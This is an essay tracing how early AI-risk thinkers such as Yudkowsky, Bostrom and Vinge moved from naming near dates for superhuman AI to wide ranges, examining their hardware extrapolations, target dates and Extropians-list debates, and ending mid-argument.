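# How early AI risk thinkers moved from naming dates to wide uncertainty about when AI would arrive, 1996 to 2014

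## Who made the predictions, and the different ways to state a date

AI risk research is the study of how machines more capable than people might harm humanity, and what people could do about it in advance. The field grew largely out of a small circle of writers who met online in the 1990s. From the beginning, these writers tried to predict when such machines would arrive, and around 2000 the dates they gave were close, including 2005, 2008, 2010 and 2021. By 2012–2014, the same people and the institutes they had founded gave ranges of a century or more, or declined to name a date.

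Many of the original texts survive, some with later corrections by their writers, so readers can examine why these people changed their minds and by how much.

### The circle and its institutions

These thinkers met on the email list of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to extend human lifespans and abilities far beyond their present limits. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In September 1998 the list held a two-week debate on the "Singularity", an idea that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had been promoting since the 1980s. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he first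 invited 34 people to comment, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and then anyone could join in.

Yudkowsky turned nineteen during that debate. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he wrote the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996 and founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The institute's tax filings at first gave its mission as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", "Friendly" meaning, roughly, benevolent towards people, so it intended to build the technology whose arrival it was predicting. By 2013 its stated mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, chiefly through research and advice, and by building such a system "as necessary". It took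 its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January of that year. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director from November 2011, wrote some of its main later statements on timing.

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had also studied physics and computational neuroscience, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. By its own account, FHI closed on 16 April 2024. One of his earliest hires was Anders Sandberg, whom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes as a fellow Extropian. AI was a side interest at first. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and that its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014). While Bostrom was writing it, FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers. One of them, Stuart Armstrong,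 also studied how accurate past predictions about AI had been.

The two institutes shared writers, readers and arguments through two blogs. FHI started Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a group blog about rationality and the future, and it later became Hanson's personal blog. Yudkowsky also wrote there, and in February 2009 he used his posts as the starting material for a new site, LessWrong. Because of these links, the fact that both institutes moved towards wide ranges at about the same time is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

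### What was supposed to happen on the date

A date means little until one knows which event it belongs to, and this circle used at least three.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) used "Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway change that would follow. He listed four ways to get there: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between a person and a machine, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence was an easier route than pure AI. His prediction could therefore have come true without AI, for example through a drug that made people superhumanly intelligent.

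Superintelligence is a more demanding idea. Bostrom (1998) defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because each does many things worse than a single person. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom posted nearly the same definition to the Extropians that August in *FAQ* (1998).

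Bostrom expected superintelligence to come soon after human-level AI, a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as a typical person. AIs would help to design better AIs, one machine could copy skills from another without repeating the training, and faster chips alone would make the same mind think faster. He also mentioned the term "weak superintelligence" for a mind with human abilities and much greater speed, which is another event that one might date. The dates for human-level AI and superintelligence are close together for someone who agrees with him, but far apart for someone who expects decades of slow improvement in between. People who seem to disagree about when AI will arrive may therefore only disagree about what happens after it reaches human level.

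Hanson pressed this point in the 1998 debate. In a message titled *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, he separated the claim that superhuman AIs will appear within a few decades from the claim that they will then transform the world within a few years. Someone can accept the first claim and still reject the second. Hanson wrote that most people accept that enormous change is possible over a billion years, but Vinge expected it in almost no time, and Hanson found no analysis to support that.

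The word "Singularity" made matters worse, since it covered several theories with different implications for forecasting. Yudkowsky (2007), on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools:

- Accelerating change, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In its strong form, technology follows smooth curves, so one can predict "with fair precision" when AI will arrive.
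- The event horizon, Vinge's view. In its strong form, nobody can predict the future after smarter-than-human minds exist.
- The intelligence explosion, the view of the statistician I. J. Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Minds that improve minds set off a chain reaction, not necessarily along a smooth curve.

Of the three theories, only the strong form of accelerating change yields a date. The other two describe what happens after the first superhuman mind arrives, and they are compatible with it arriving in 2010 or in 2300. Someone who believes in the intelligence explosion therefore needs another basis for naming a year.

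Comparing the dates in two of Bostrom's papers can easily mislead. In the 1998 paper, he outlined the case for superintelligence arriving within the first third of the twenty-first century. A few years later, in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he outlined the case for human-level machine intelligence within the next half century. The later claim is weaker because it concerns an easier event and allows more time. But in both papers he was making a case, not giving his best guess, so the difference doesn't show that his best guess changed. By 2014 he had nearly dropped the word "singularity". In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, he tells readers that the book is not about the ideas people group under the name "the singularity".

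### Five ways to speak about timing

The simplest way to state a date is to name a single year, such as "AI will arrive in 2020". This doesn't show how sure the speaker is. Some people who say it mean that AI will almost certainly arrive within a year or two of 2020, while others mean that 2020 is their best guess and they would not be amazed by 2060.

A target date is a single year by which a project aims to finish, which may not be the year it is expected to finish. An engineer can honestly aim for 2010 while believing that the chance of success by then is one in five. The difference matters a good deal in this circle because one leading member was planning to build the machine himself.

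A range gives an earliest and a latest year. Vinge gave one in 1993, seven years before the Singularity Institute existed: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He used calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the last thirty years, and a fixed date can't keep moving back. Vinge based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought machines were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of a human brain. Counted from 1992, that gives 2002 to 2032, which is close to Vinge's range, though he did not say he had taken his from theirs.

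Vinge did not state a probability, so "surprised" might mean that he gave the years outside his range one chance in twenty, or one in four. He also wrote that there might be no Singularity if a minority at the same workshop were right. They suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, which would leave 1992 computers as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain.

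A probability distribution over dates gives, for every year *t*, the forecaster's probability *F*(*t*) that the event will have happened by the end of that year. Forecasters usually summarize the distribution with three percentiles, the years by which *F* reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% year is the median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, and the number of years between the 10% and 90% points measures the distribution's width. Some forecasters publish just one point. Vinge quotes Good, who in the 1960s thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which means Good's *F*(2000) was greater than 0.5. Probabilistic forecasts of this event are therefore older than any of the dates given around 2000.

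Suppose that two people, Ada and Ben, write down their views in 2010. Both are invented.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |
| Ben | 2020 | 2050 | 2200 |

If a journalist asked Ada and Ben for a year, both would say 2050. But the middle 80% of Ada's forecast covers twenty years, while Ben's covers a hundred and eighty. Ben has more reason to hurry, because he gives a tenth of his probability to the next ten years and Ada gives that decade much less. He still sounds more sceptical than Ada, because he thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will not have arrived by 2200. A forecast can therefore be wide without being late, and widening it can make the near future more worrying.

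Medians tend to hide the chance that the event never happens. If Ben put that chance at 20%, his *F* would level off at 80% and he would have no 90% year to report. He might then give his dates on the assumption that the event happens at some time. In that case 2050 would be his median even if he gave the event only a 40% chance of happening by then, because 40 is half of 80. Two surveys or essays can differ by decades just because one makes this assumption and the other doesn't.

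The last way to speak about timing is to decline to give a date. A person may refuse to give any estimate, or may refuse only a narrow one, for example by saying that nobody can name the decade and then offering rough probabilities for the century. Raffi Khatchadourian, in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), observed that Bostrom rarely makes concrete predictions and works with probability theory instead, an approach that is agnostic about the date but still allows numerical estimates.

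### Three changes that look alike

Between 2000 and 2014, members of this circle went from publishing near dates to giving wide ranges or declining to name a date. This change could have three explanations. Their central estimates may have moved, for example from a median of 2020 to one of 2050, perhaps because a project failed. They may have kept the same central estimates but widened the ranges around them, perhaps after reading about overconfidence. Or they may have believed much the same thing throughout and changed only what they were willing to publish, perhaps because they wanted academic respectability.

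Bostrom's 1998 paper shows how hard these are to tell apart. In a postscript added in March 2008, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had never meant to deny that one could also make a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%. The original abstract does use the word "case", and the original text is more tentative than its headline, so the postscript is less of a retreat than it may first appear. In 1998 Bostrom already called one of his key estimates, the time that neuroscience would need, "a wild guess". He also warned that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, has little predictive force beyond about fifteen years, after which one must accept "a greater uncertainty interval". But the 1998 text gives no overall probability, so nobody can say whether his median then fell before or after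 2033. The postscript is therefore firm evidence that he became more willing to state a number, but weak evidence either way on whether the number itself had changed.

Vinge gave a range before others named single years, so forecasters did not simply progress from single years to ranges. His range spanned twenty-five years, while some later statements spanned a century or more. In notes for a talk in July 2010, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) repeated the years 2005 and 2030 and stood by them, calling the Singularity the most likely outcome for the relatively near future, barring catastrophe. Five of the twenty-five years had passed without the event, but he changed neither end of the range. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had lived through the same years and seen the same computers get faster, so the passing of time did not by itself force anyone to widen a forecast.

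## How the dates of 1996 to 2001 were reached

Yudkowsky gave all four dates: 2005, 2008, 2010 and 2021. He based 2021 on the trend in computer speed. He chose 2010 and 2005 as targets because he wanted AI to arrive before another technology he feared, and he moved to 2008 mainly because he had come to believe he could build the AI himself.

### Computer speed and the year 2021

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he wrote the first version of *Staring into the Singularity*, and he revised it for years. He opened *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001) with a question: if computing speeds double every two years, what happens when AIs do the research? His answer, which the blogger Laurel Papworth copied out in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), takes three steps:

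1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. It takes two years because researchers need two years of work to make computers twice as fast.
3. AI researchers would run on the computers they improve. Once those computers are twice as fast, the AIs get through two years of work in one calendar year.

The first doubling after AIs reach human level therefore takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

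2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the AIs think 1,024 times as fast as they did at the start, and the remaining doublings together take less than a day and a half.

This series gives only the time between human-level AI and the point where speed becomes infinite, which is four years. To get a calendar year, Yudkowsky told readers to take current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, and wrote that "the numbers match in: 2021". The natural reading is that computers equal the brain in 2021, so the series ends in 2025. If that date already includes the four years, computers equal the brain in 2017. Either way, all but four years of the wait comes from the hardware estimate.

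The essay's opening names these three inputs without giving their values. Yudkowsky mentioned one of them in an email of January 2001, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, where he recalled an old estimate that matching a human takes 10^17 operations per second. For the current speed one can borrow a figure from Bostrom, who put the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Then:

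wait = doubling time × log₂(10^17 ÷ (1.5 × 10^12)) ≈ doubling time × 16

With a doubling time of eighteen months, the wait is twenty-four years and ends in about December 2021. This calculation is a reconstruction, and the match may be luck, since other inputs would also give 2021 and Yudkowsky paired his 10^17 with 2025. The date depends heavily on the doubling time. The same calculation gives 2013 with a doubling time of twelve months, which Bostrom thought the latest figures suggested, and 2029 with one of two years, the figure in the essay's first line.

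An earlier version of the essay gave a later date, with computers reaching human equivalence "at around 2035". Hanson quoted the passage to the Extropians list in September 1998, in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. In his reply to Hanson (1998), Damien Sullivan, another list member, disputed the passage's premise that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced the past doublings. He pointed out that engineers already used programs to lay out chips and to simulate them before building them, so each generation of computers was helping to design the next.

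This is a good objection, because computers had been speeding up their own improvement for years and the doubling time had shortened only a little. A defender could answer that people still did most of the thinking, which limited the speed of improvement. But then the doubling time halves only if AIs take over all of the work and nothing else slows progress, such as the time it takes to build a factory.

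In his reply to Hanson (1998), Yudkowsky described the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified assuming that an eighteen-month doubling time would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He also thought the scenario was too pessimistic because it left out quantum computing, gains in intelligence as opposed to speed, and nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). When Hanson (1998) replied that this was by far the most technical argument about timing on Yudkowsky's web pages, Yudkowsky (1998) refused to produce a better one. He wrote that he could fake a graph from past trends, but it would be "a statistical lie", and that he had enough confidence in his rough models.

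In 1998, then, the hardware date was not his best guess. His confidence rested on his own ability. Given as much computing power as a human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", he thought he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. With much less computing power, he thought he would need about ten years and a substantial fraction of the Internet. Counting ten years from September 1998, he already had grounds for saying 2008 while his essay said 2035, provided that someone gave him help on that scale. Much of the apparent movement in his dates comes from the difference between projecting the hardware trend and estimating what he could do with enough help.

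### A target set by a deadline

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced a long strategy document to the Extropians. "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010," he wrote in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000). The document, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), described how to build a "seed AI", which starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself until it is more intelligent. He called the plan an "interventionist timeline" because it described how to change the future rather than projecting its course. He repeated the 2010 target, said 2005 would be preferable, and warned that the target was "not the most likely date".

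He explained the choice in an appendix. For each technology he estimated a date at "Current Rate No Singularity", or CRNS, meaning when it would arrive if progress continued at its present pace, nobody intervened, and none of the other technologies came first to speed it up. His main estimates were:

| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010, or earlier |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices that link a mind to a computer and raise its intelligence | 2020 |
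| Uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer | 2040 |

He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to nuclear war or to war with nanotechnological weapons, and he projected that without intervention such weapons would destroy the world. A superhuman AI might prevent this, but at the current rate it would come ten years too late. So he looked for a helpful technology that people could bring forward by at least ten years. He thought uploading was thirty years behind and hard to speed up, while AI was only ten years behind and fairly easy to invest in. The target of 2005 to 2010 follows from this comparison.

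The year 2010 therefore rests on a forecast about nanotechnology. If Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology in 2030, he would have expected AI to arrive first without any help, and would have had no reason to name 2010. Although his plan lists stages, he did not get the year by estimating how long each part of an AI would take to write. He imagined an institute with one or two full-time developers at first and perhaps a couple of dozen people later, and wrote that this might not be enough to reach the Singularity in 2005 or 2010. He increasingly suspected that the deadline would turn out to be nearer 2005, in which case he thought meeting it was "not impossible, but it's damned tenuous".

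Someone who sets a target like this claims that meeting it is possible and would be early enough to help, but not that success is likely. A missed target is therefore weak evidence against the forecast behind it. When 2010 passed without a seed AI, the plan had failed, but the date Yudkowsky had estimated for AI at the current rate, 2020, was still ten years away.

His reasoning predated the plan. In March 1999 Lyle Burkhead, another member of the list, quoted him in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999). Yudkowsky's most realistic estimates were 2020 for a seed AI and before 2015 for nanotechnological war. His most optimistic date for the project was 2006, and his earliest date for the war was 2003. The later target was thus close to the optimistic end of his estimates, as one would expect of a deadline.

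Yudkowsky also used probabilities in the plan to forecast when nanotechnology would arrive. He started from Drexler's prediction of 2015, which Wired had printed in 1995, compared it with other experts' guesses, and adjusted for developments since. He gave a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and a median of 2012, which he then moved to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investments. Elsewhere in the plan he wrote that people should express beliefs "in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties". He already knew how to state a probability distribution, and thought it right to do so, while he was giving single years for AI, so ignorance of the method can't explain why his wide distributions for AI came so much later.

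This forecast also turned out badly. Nobody had built Drexler's kind of nanotechnology by the end of 2020, so the true date fell outside the range he had given a 95% chance of containing it. The 2010 target was urgent only because of that range. For AI he gave only the year 2020, which he called a best guess, and he left the explanation of his CRNS numbers for a later page.

The year 2008 also first appeared in this period, in a fanciful "hoped-for timeline" that Yudkowsky posted in October 1999 to an email thread called *The next 100 months* (1999). In it, the Singularity Institute borrows all the spare computing power on the planet on 8 January 2008. The seed AI begins rewriting itself at 9 a.m. Eastern time, and the Singularity is complete by 2 p.m. A hundred months from October 1999 runs to February 2008, so the year probably came from the thread's title rather than an estimate.

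In the 2001 version of *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky still wrote of targets and said he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur. His target date was 2005, which he thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting through AI if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. The Singularity Institute hoped to finish in about 2008. The essay also included the date 2021, but none of the three was a plain statement of when he thought the Singularity would happen.

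### Why 2025 became 2008

He did make such a statement on the Extropians list in January 2001, when he named some beliefs that he had changed over the years. One was the date of the Singularity, which had "moved from 2025 to 2008". Jim Fehlinger, a programmer who had been reading his essays since 1997, was delighted. In *What's in store for 2008?* (2001), Fehlinger recalled that the date had first been 2035, then 2025, and was now 2008, which would come before he had paid off his mortgage. Fehlinger was working from memory, but the passage that Hanson quoted in 1998 confirms 2035, at least as a date for human-equivalent computers.

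Fehlinger did not believe the 2008 date himself. He thought that year's hardware would still be too crude to compare with a brain, even if someone joined together every computer on the planet. He asked whether Yudkowsky was counting on a software breakthrough or a new kind of hardware.

In a reply of 17 January, Yudkowsky (2001) gave four reasons for the change. The main one was software. He had once pictured the Singularity as a distant event in which all of humanity pooled its computers and expertise to build the seed AI. Since then, he wrote, he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. By then he had also added a note to the plan, saying that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a small private team to do what he had thought would take a whole industry.

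His second reason was that neurons are slow. They fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can take very few steps in sequence during a single thought, and it makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. Yudkowsky compared it to running a spreadsheet on a 200-hertz processor, which would also need massive parallel power to do something quite simple. A modern chip takes its steps millions of times faster and might do the same job in sequence with far less total computation. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude".

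Yudkowsky did not show a calculation, but one can reconstruct how this cut changes a date. Suppose that he expected computers to reach 10^17 operations per second in 2025, and that speed doubles every eighteen months.

| | Power needed, in operations per second | Doublings saved | Years saved | New date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimate | 10^17 | 0 | 0 | 2025 |
| Cut by a factor of 1,000 | 10^14 | 10.0 | 15 | 2010 |
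| Cut by a factor of 10,000 | 10^13 | 13.3 | 20 | 2005 |

The new dates run from 2005 to 2010, a range that includes 2008. At this doubling time, each factor of ten in the brain estimate shifts the date by about five years, so a single argument about neurons, which he had not worked out in any detail, was enough to move the date by as much as two decades.

The fit is suspiciously good, though, because if the brain estimate alone moved his date from 2025 to about 2008, his other reasons, including the one he called the main reason, should have moved it earlier still. He probably formed a new overall impression and then listed what had influenced it, rather than adding up separate effects. The comparison of the brain to a slow spreadsheet gives a reason to think that some of the brain's activity makes up for slow neurons, but it doesn't show how large the cut should be. A factor of ten would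 fit the argument as well as a factor of ten thousand.

One of the remaining two reasons was that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, as had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of the idea of the Singularity, to a lesser extent. The other was that he had changed the question he was asking. He used to ask how ludicrous it was to imagine collecting his state pension, and now he asked how soon he would have to act on any plan that he wanted to carry out before the Singularity. The new question calls for an early date, because someone with such a plan should work to the first year in which the Singularity is a serious possibility, not the year by which it is as likely as not. Some of the move to 2008 may therefore have come from reporting an earlier point in the same probability distribution. That can't explain the whole move, because he told Fehlinger that 2025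 was now "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity", which is a claim about when he expected it.

Brian Atkins (2001), one of the institute's founders, defended the date in the same thread, telling Fehlinger that computing power was "not going to be a problem for Singularity in 2008". He expected desktop chips to run at about 20 gigahertz by then and thought some form of molecular electronics was almost certain. Ordinary desktop chips in 2008 ran at about 3 gigahertz, although each now contained several processors.

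Samantha Atkins, a software engineer on the list, asked the hardest questions. On 18 January, Atkins (2001) asked where Yudkowsky had written up his design, and where his development plans, funding and staff were. She called the argument about neurons an interesting theory and asked for a write-up, evidence and preferably peer review. Chris Hibbert (2001) thought this unfair. He objected that Yudkowsky had only explained why his personal projection had changed, and that the reasons might be tentative, private or meant as a conservative guess for planning. Hibbert still found some of the reasoning "speculative and optimistic at best". Atkins (2001) answered him that strong claims about what is coming and when need some evidence before anyone takes them seriously, and that a project due to deliver in "a mere 7 years" should have some visible engineering.

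Yudkowsky answered her that evening. He wrote that he had claimed to think he knew how to build the AI, not to have drawn up an architecture, raised money or hired anyone. The institute first needed tax-exempt status. Then he had to make the design detailed enough for engineers to start work, and after that the institute had to find the money and the engineers. He said he was closer to the "first line of code" than he had been a couple of years before. On peer review, he said he was not making a career out of the argument about neurons, and had not made one out of the old estimate of 10^17 operations per second in 2025. He saw it as his responsibility to pick the argument that seemed best, "whether peer-reviewed or not", and make his best guess with it.

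As a general rule this is reasonable, because anyone who has to act must use the best guess available. But Samantha Atkins pointed out a weakness in her reply (2001). Yudkowsky was betting his whole strategy on these arguments, with the highest stakes imaginable, so she wanted as many competent people as possible to examine them and thought his best guesses alone were unlikely to be enough. The exchange also shows that the main reason for 2008 had little support. Nobody could check a design that existed mostly in Yudkowsky's head, whereas an outsider could check a hardware trend, at least roughly. He also had no record of finished AI projects from which to judge how long this one would take.

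### A range made by stretching a guess

Yudkowsky's date moved nearer before it became less certain. In January 2001, he told Fehlinger not to rely on escaping the mortgage, because "the range still goes up to 2020". The year 2020, now the latest in his range, had been his realistic estimate in 1999 and his estimate for AI without intervention in January 2000.

In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky reportedly guessed that the final stage of seed AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The guess is recorded in the entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* in an online archive of failed AI predictions, which attributes it to *Creating Friendly AI*, a long technical document he wrote for the Singularity Institute that year. The entry quotes a later forum post rather than the document itself, so the exact wording is uncertain, but the dates agree with what he told Fehlinger.

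Yudkowsky later recalled that "a few years back" he would have said the Singularity would come between 2005 and 2020. He had reached that range by starting from his "real guess", around 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside it. The remark survives as an undated quotation. He must have made it after giving up the range, so probably some years after 2001.

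This method added three years at the near end and five at the far end, widening a seven-year guess to a fifteen-year range. The result depends heavily on the first guess, and psychologists had already found that people who adjust outward from a starting point usually stop too soon. Moving the ends by a few years will not correct a guess that is wrong by decades.

His own arithmetic implied a much wider range than the one he gave in 2001. He had just changed his estimate of the brain's computing power by a factor of at least a thousand, based on an argument he had not written up. He should have allowed for the possibility that his estimate from a few years earlier was right, which would have returned the date to 2025, five years outside his range. If the minority at Vinge's 1992 workshop were right to suspect that computers were ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, adequate hardware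 would have taken some fifty years longer. None of this includes any doubt about whether his design would work.

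## Giving up the target date and the hardware argument, 2001 to 2010

In 2001, predictions that AI would arrive soon were based on Yudkowsky's plan to build it himself within a few years and on a trend in computer speed that was easy to extrapolate. By 2010, he had given up the plan, and computer speed no longer seemed enough to predict a date.

### The plan to build AI quickly

Yudkowsky was working on safety while the Singularity Institute still hoped to finish in about 2008. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published in June 2001, described how to design an AI that would be benevolent towards people. He later said that he had noticed the problem without really believing he could fail to solve it.

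That changed in late 2002, when Yudkowsky looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that they would have killed everyone if anyone had built them. He described this turning point in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one of a series of autobiographical posts (Yudkowsky, 2008). Until then he had assumed that a superintelligence would be too intelligent to go wrong. He had also put together careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, and used to say that anyone who paused to work on safety would lose to a rival who didn't. He now decided that he had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet."

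A project in that position can't set a target date like 2008, as it could if it knew roughly what to do and lacked only money and programmers. In January 2001 Yudkowsky had told Samantha Atkins that he was getting closer to the first line of code. After late 2002 he thought he should not write it until he had made some discoveries that he didn't know how to make. In the comments under the 2008 post, he said his standard was a precise definition of friendliness and a mathematical proof, probably done with a computer's help, that the AI would start out meeting that definition. He gave no date for the proof.

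The posts are less helpful on when Yudkowsky expected somebody to build AI. Neither *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* nor *My Best and Worst Mistake*, in which he went over his early ideas about intelligence, mentions 2005, 2008 or any other predicted year, although he published both in the year when the institute had once hoped to finish. He does connect the change to speed, writing in one comment that researchers can't see what the problem demands of them until they put their rivals and "the ticking clock" out of their minds. But this is advice about how to work, and it assumes that time is limited.

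In a message from 9 December 2002, which a commenter found, Yudkowsky explained why the institute worked on AI rather than on enhancing human intelligence. He wrote that nobody was willing to pay for enhancement and that "Moore's Law goes on ticking". He still saw faster computers as a reason to hurry at about the time he gave up his own target date.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected to the new plan in the same comments. He expected making an AI safe to take longer than building the first powerful one, so a team that insisted on solving safety first would probably finish too late to matter. Yudkowsky replied that these aren't separate tasks, because research on safe AI is AI research with most possible designs ruled out. Legg's objection relied on a forecast of what other people would do, which would stay the same even if Yudkowsky dropped his own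 target date.

Yudkowsky later told visitors to his personal website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and added, "I do not share his opinions." The cutoff covers all four of the early dates and *Creating Friendly AI*, so he was rejecting a whole body of thought, not only a forecast. The notice does not mention timing, so it does not show which of his opinions about dates he had given up.

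Yudkowsky's changing view of what money could buy is better evidence. In 1998 he wanted the help of a Manhattan Project, and in 2001 he thought a hundred million dollars a year would give him a reasonable chance of finishing by 2005. At the end of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted for a book that Bostrom co-edited, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined the Gates Foundation offering a hundred million dollars for work on safe AI. He predicted that a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to fit and produce a mess of false solutions. He feared that a Manhattan Project would only add noise. In 2008 a commenter asked how long AI would take if people spent a trillion dollars a year on it, and whether a hundred billion would get anywhere. Yudkowsky answered that the hundred billion "could slow down progress quite a bit".

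The 2006 passage is about safety, and the 2008 reply is partly a joke. But someone who believes this can't name a year by asking for a budget, as Yudkowsky did in 2001.

The chapter also gives a reason to start early that doesn't depend on a date. Yudkowsky cited a "ten-year rule" that nobody does outstanding work in any field without at least ten years of effort. People who might make progress on safe AI therefore have to start training full-time years before the world urgently needs them. In 2000 he had justified the rush by the threat of nanotechnological war. The 2006 argument relies instead on how long training takes, so it applies to anyone who sees a real chance of AI within twenty years or so, even if their median estimate is much later.

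### What became of Bostrom's hardware dates

According to the hardware argument, AI will arrive at about the time computers match the processing power of the brain. Bostrom gave a careful version of the argument in his 1998 paper, and the postscripts he added over the next ten years show how well it held up.

Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because many neurons seem to fire together just to send one clear signal. For a low figure he used 10^14, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had worked out by comparing the retina with computer programs that find edges in images. He expected supercomputers to reach the low figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether speeds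 doubled every twelve months or every eighteen. (His years run slightly later than a straight calculation from his 1997 starting point.)

| Date of text | Computer speed, in operations per second | Remarks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 1.5 × 10^12, the fastest then running | Neuroscience might supply the principles by 2012 |
| October 1998 | 10^13, on order for 2000 | None |
| August 2000 | Over 10^15, planned for about 2005 | Software progress is harder to quantify |
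| October 2005 | 2.6 × 10^14, the fastest then running | No dramatic breakthrough in general AI |
| March 2008 | None given | No major breakthrough; superintelligence by 2033 less than 50% likely |

Computing power grew on schedule. Between the end of 1997 and October 2005 the record speed rose by a factor of 173, doubling about every thirteen months, which is close to the faster of Bostrom's two rates. It passed Moravec's figure within the window of 2004 to 2008. The fastest computer of 2005 had about a quarter of the speed that IBM had planned in 2000, but at this rate of growth the shortfall amounts to a delay of only about two years.

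AI did not arrive when the hardware did, which counts against the view that a computer as fast as a brain is most of what AI requires. It doesn't refute the 1998 paper, because Bostrom had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to machines as fast as the record-holding computer, and had guessed that neuroscience would need until 2012.

Meanwhile, the high estimate had risen. Bostrom's 2005 postscript described Blue Brain, a project by IBM and a Swiss research institute to simulate each neuron in a small column of cortex in great detail. Simulating a whole brain that way would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, about 200 times his old upper figure. At his two doubling rates, computers would reach that speed in about 2021 or 2030. Estimates for the brain now spanned more than five powers of ten instead of three, so even the part of the forecast based on a steady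 trend had widened.

In the fourth postscript, from March 2008, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. He gave no reasons and wrote only of "great uncertainty" about whether and when it would happen. Hardware probably wasn't his main worry, because he had always thought that simplified neurons would be enough, and even Blue Brain's level of detail would come within reach of the largest machines by about 2030. Most of his doubt was presumably about the software, or about some catastrophe that might stop the work. He kept the hardware argument as a reason to take arrival by 2033 seriously, but it no longer supported a best guess, if it ever had.

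### Why a trend in computing power gives no date

Yudkowsky wrote out the case against the hardware argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of dialogues in which he argues with past forecasters. The first is an imaginary conversation with Moravec in 1988. Moravec had predicted AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second, which was then his estimate of the brain's computing speed. Yudkowsky dates the first machine of that speed to 2008, but Bostrom's first postscript mentions one on order for 2000. On either date, the hardware came no later than Moravec expected.

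The argument fits into a few symbols. Let *H*(*t*) be the computing power available in year *t*, and *K*(*t*) what people know by then about how minds and algorithms work. Let *R*(*K*) be the computing power that people with that knowledge would need in order to build an AI. AI becomes possible in the first year when

*H*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*))

The conclusion then follows from four premises:

1. The date depends on all three of these: computing power, knowledge, and the amount of computing that a given level of knowledge calls for.
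2. Computing power has followed a steady trend, so forecasters can extrapolate it.
3. Nobody has a graph of knowledge over time.
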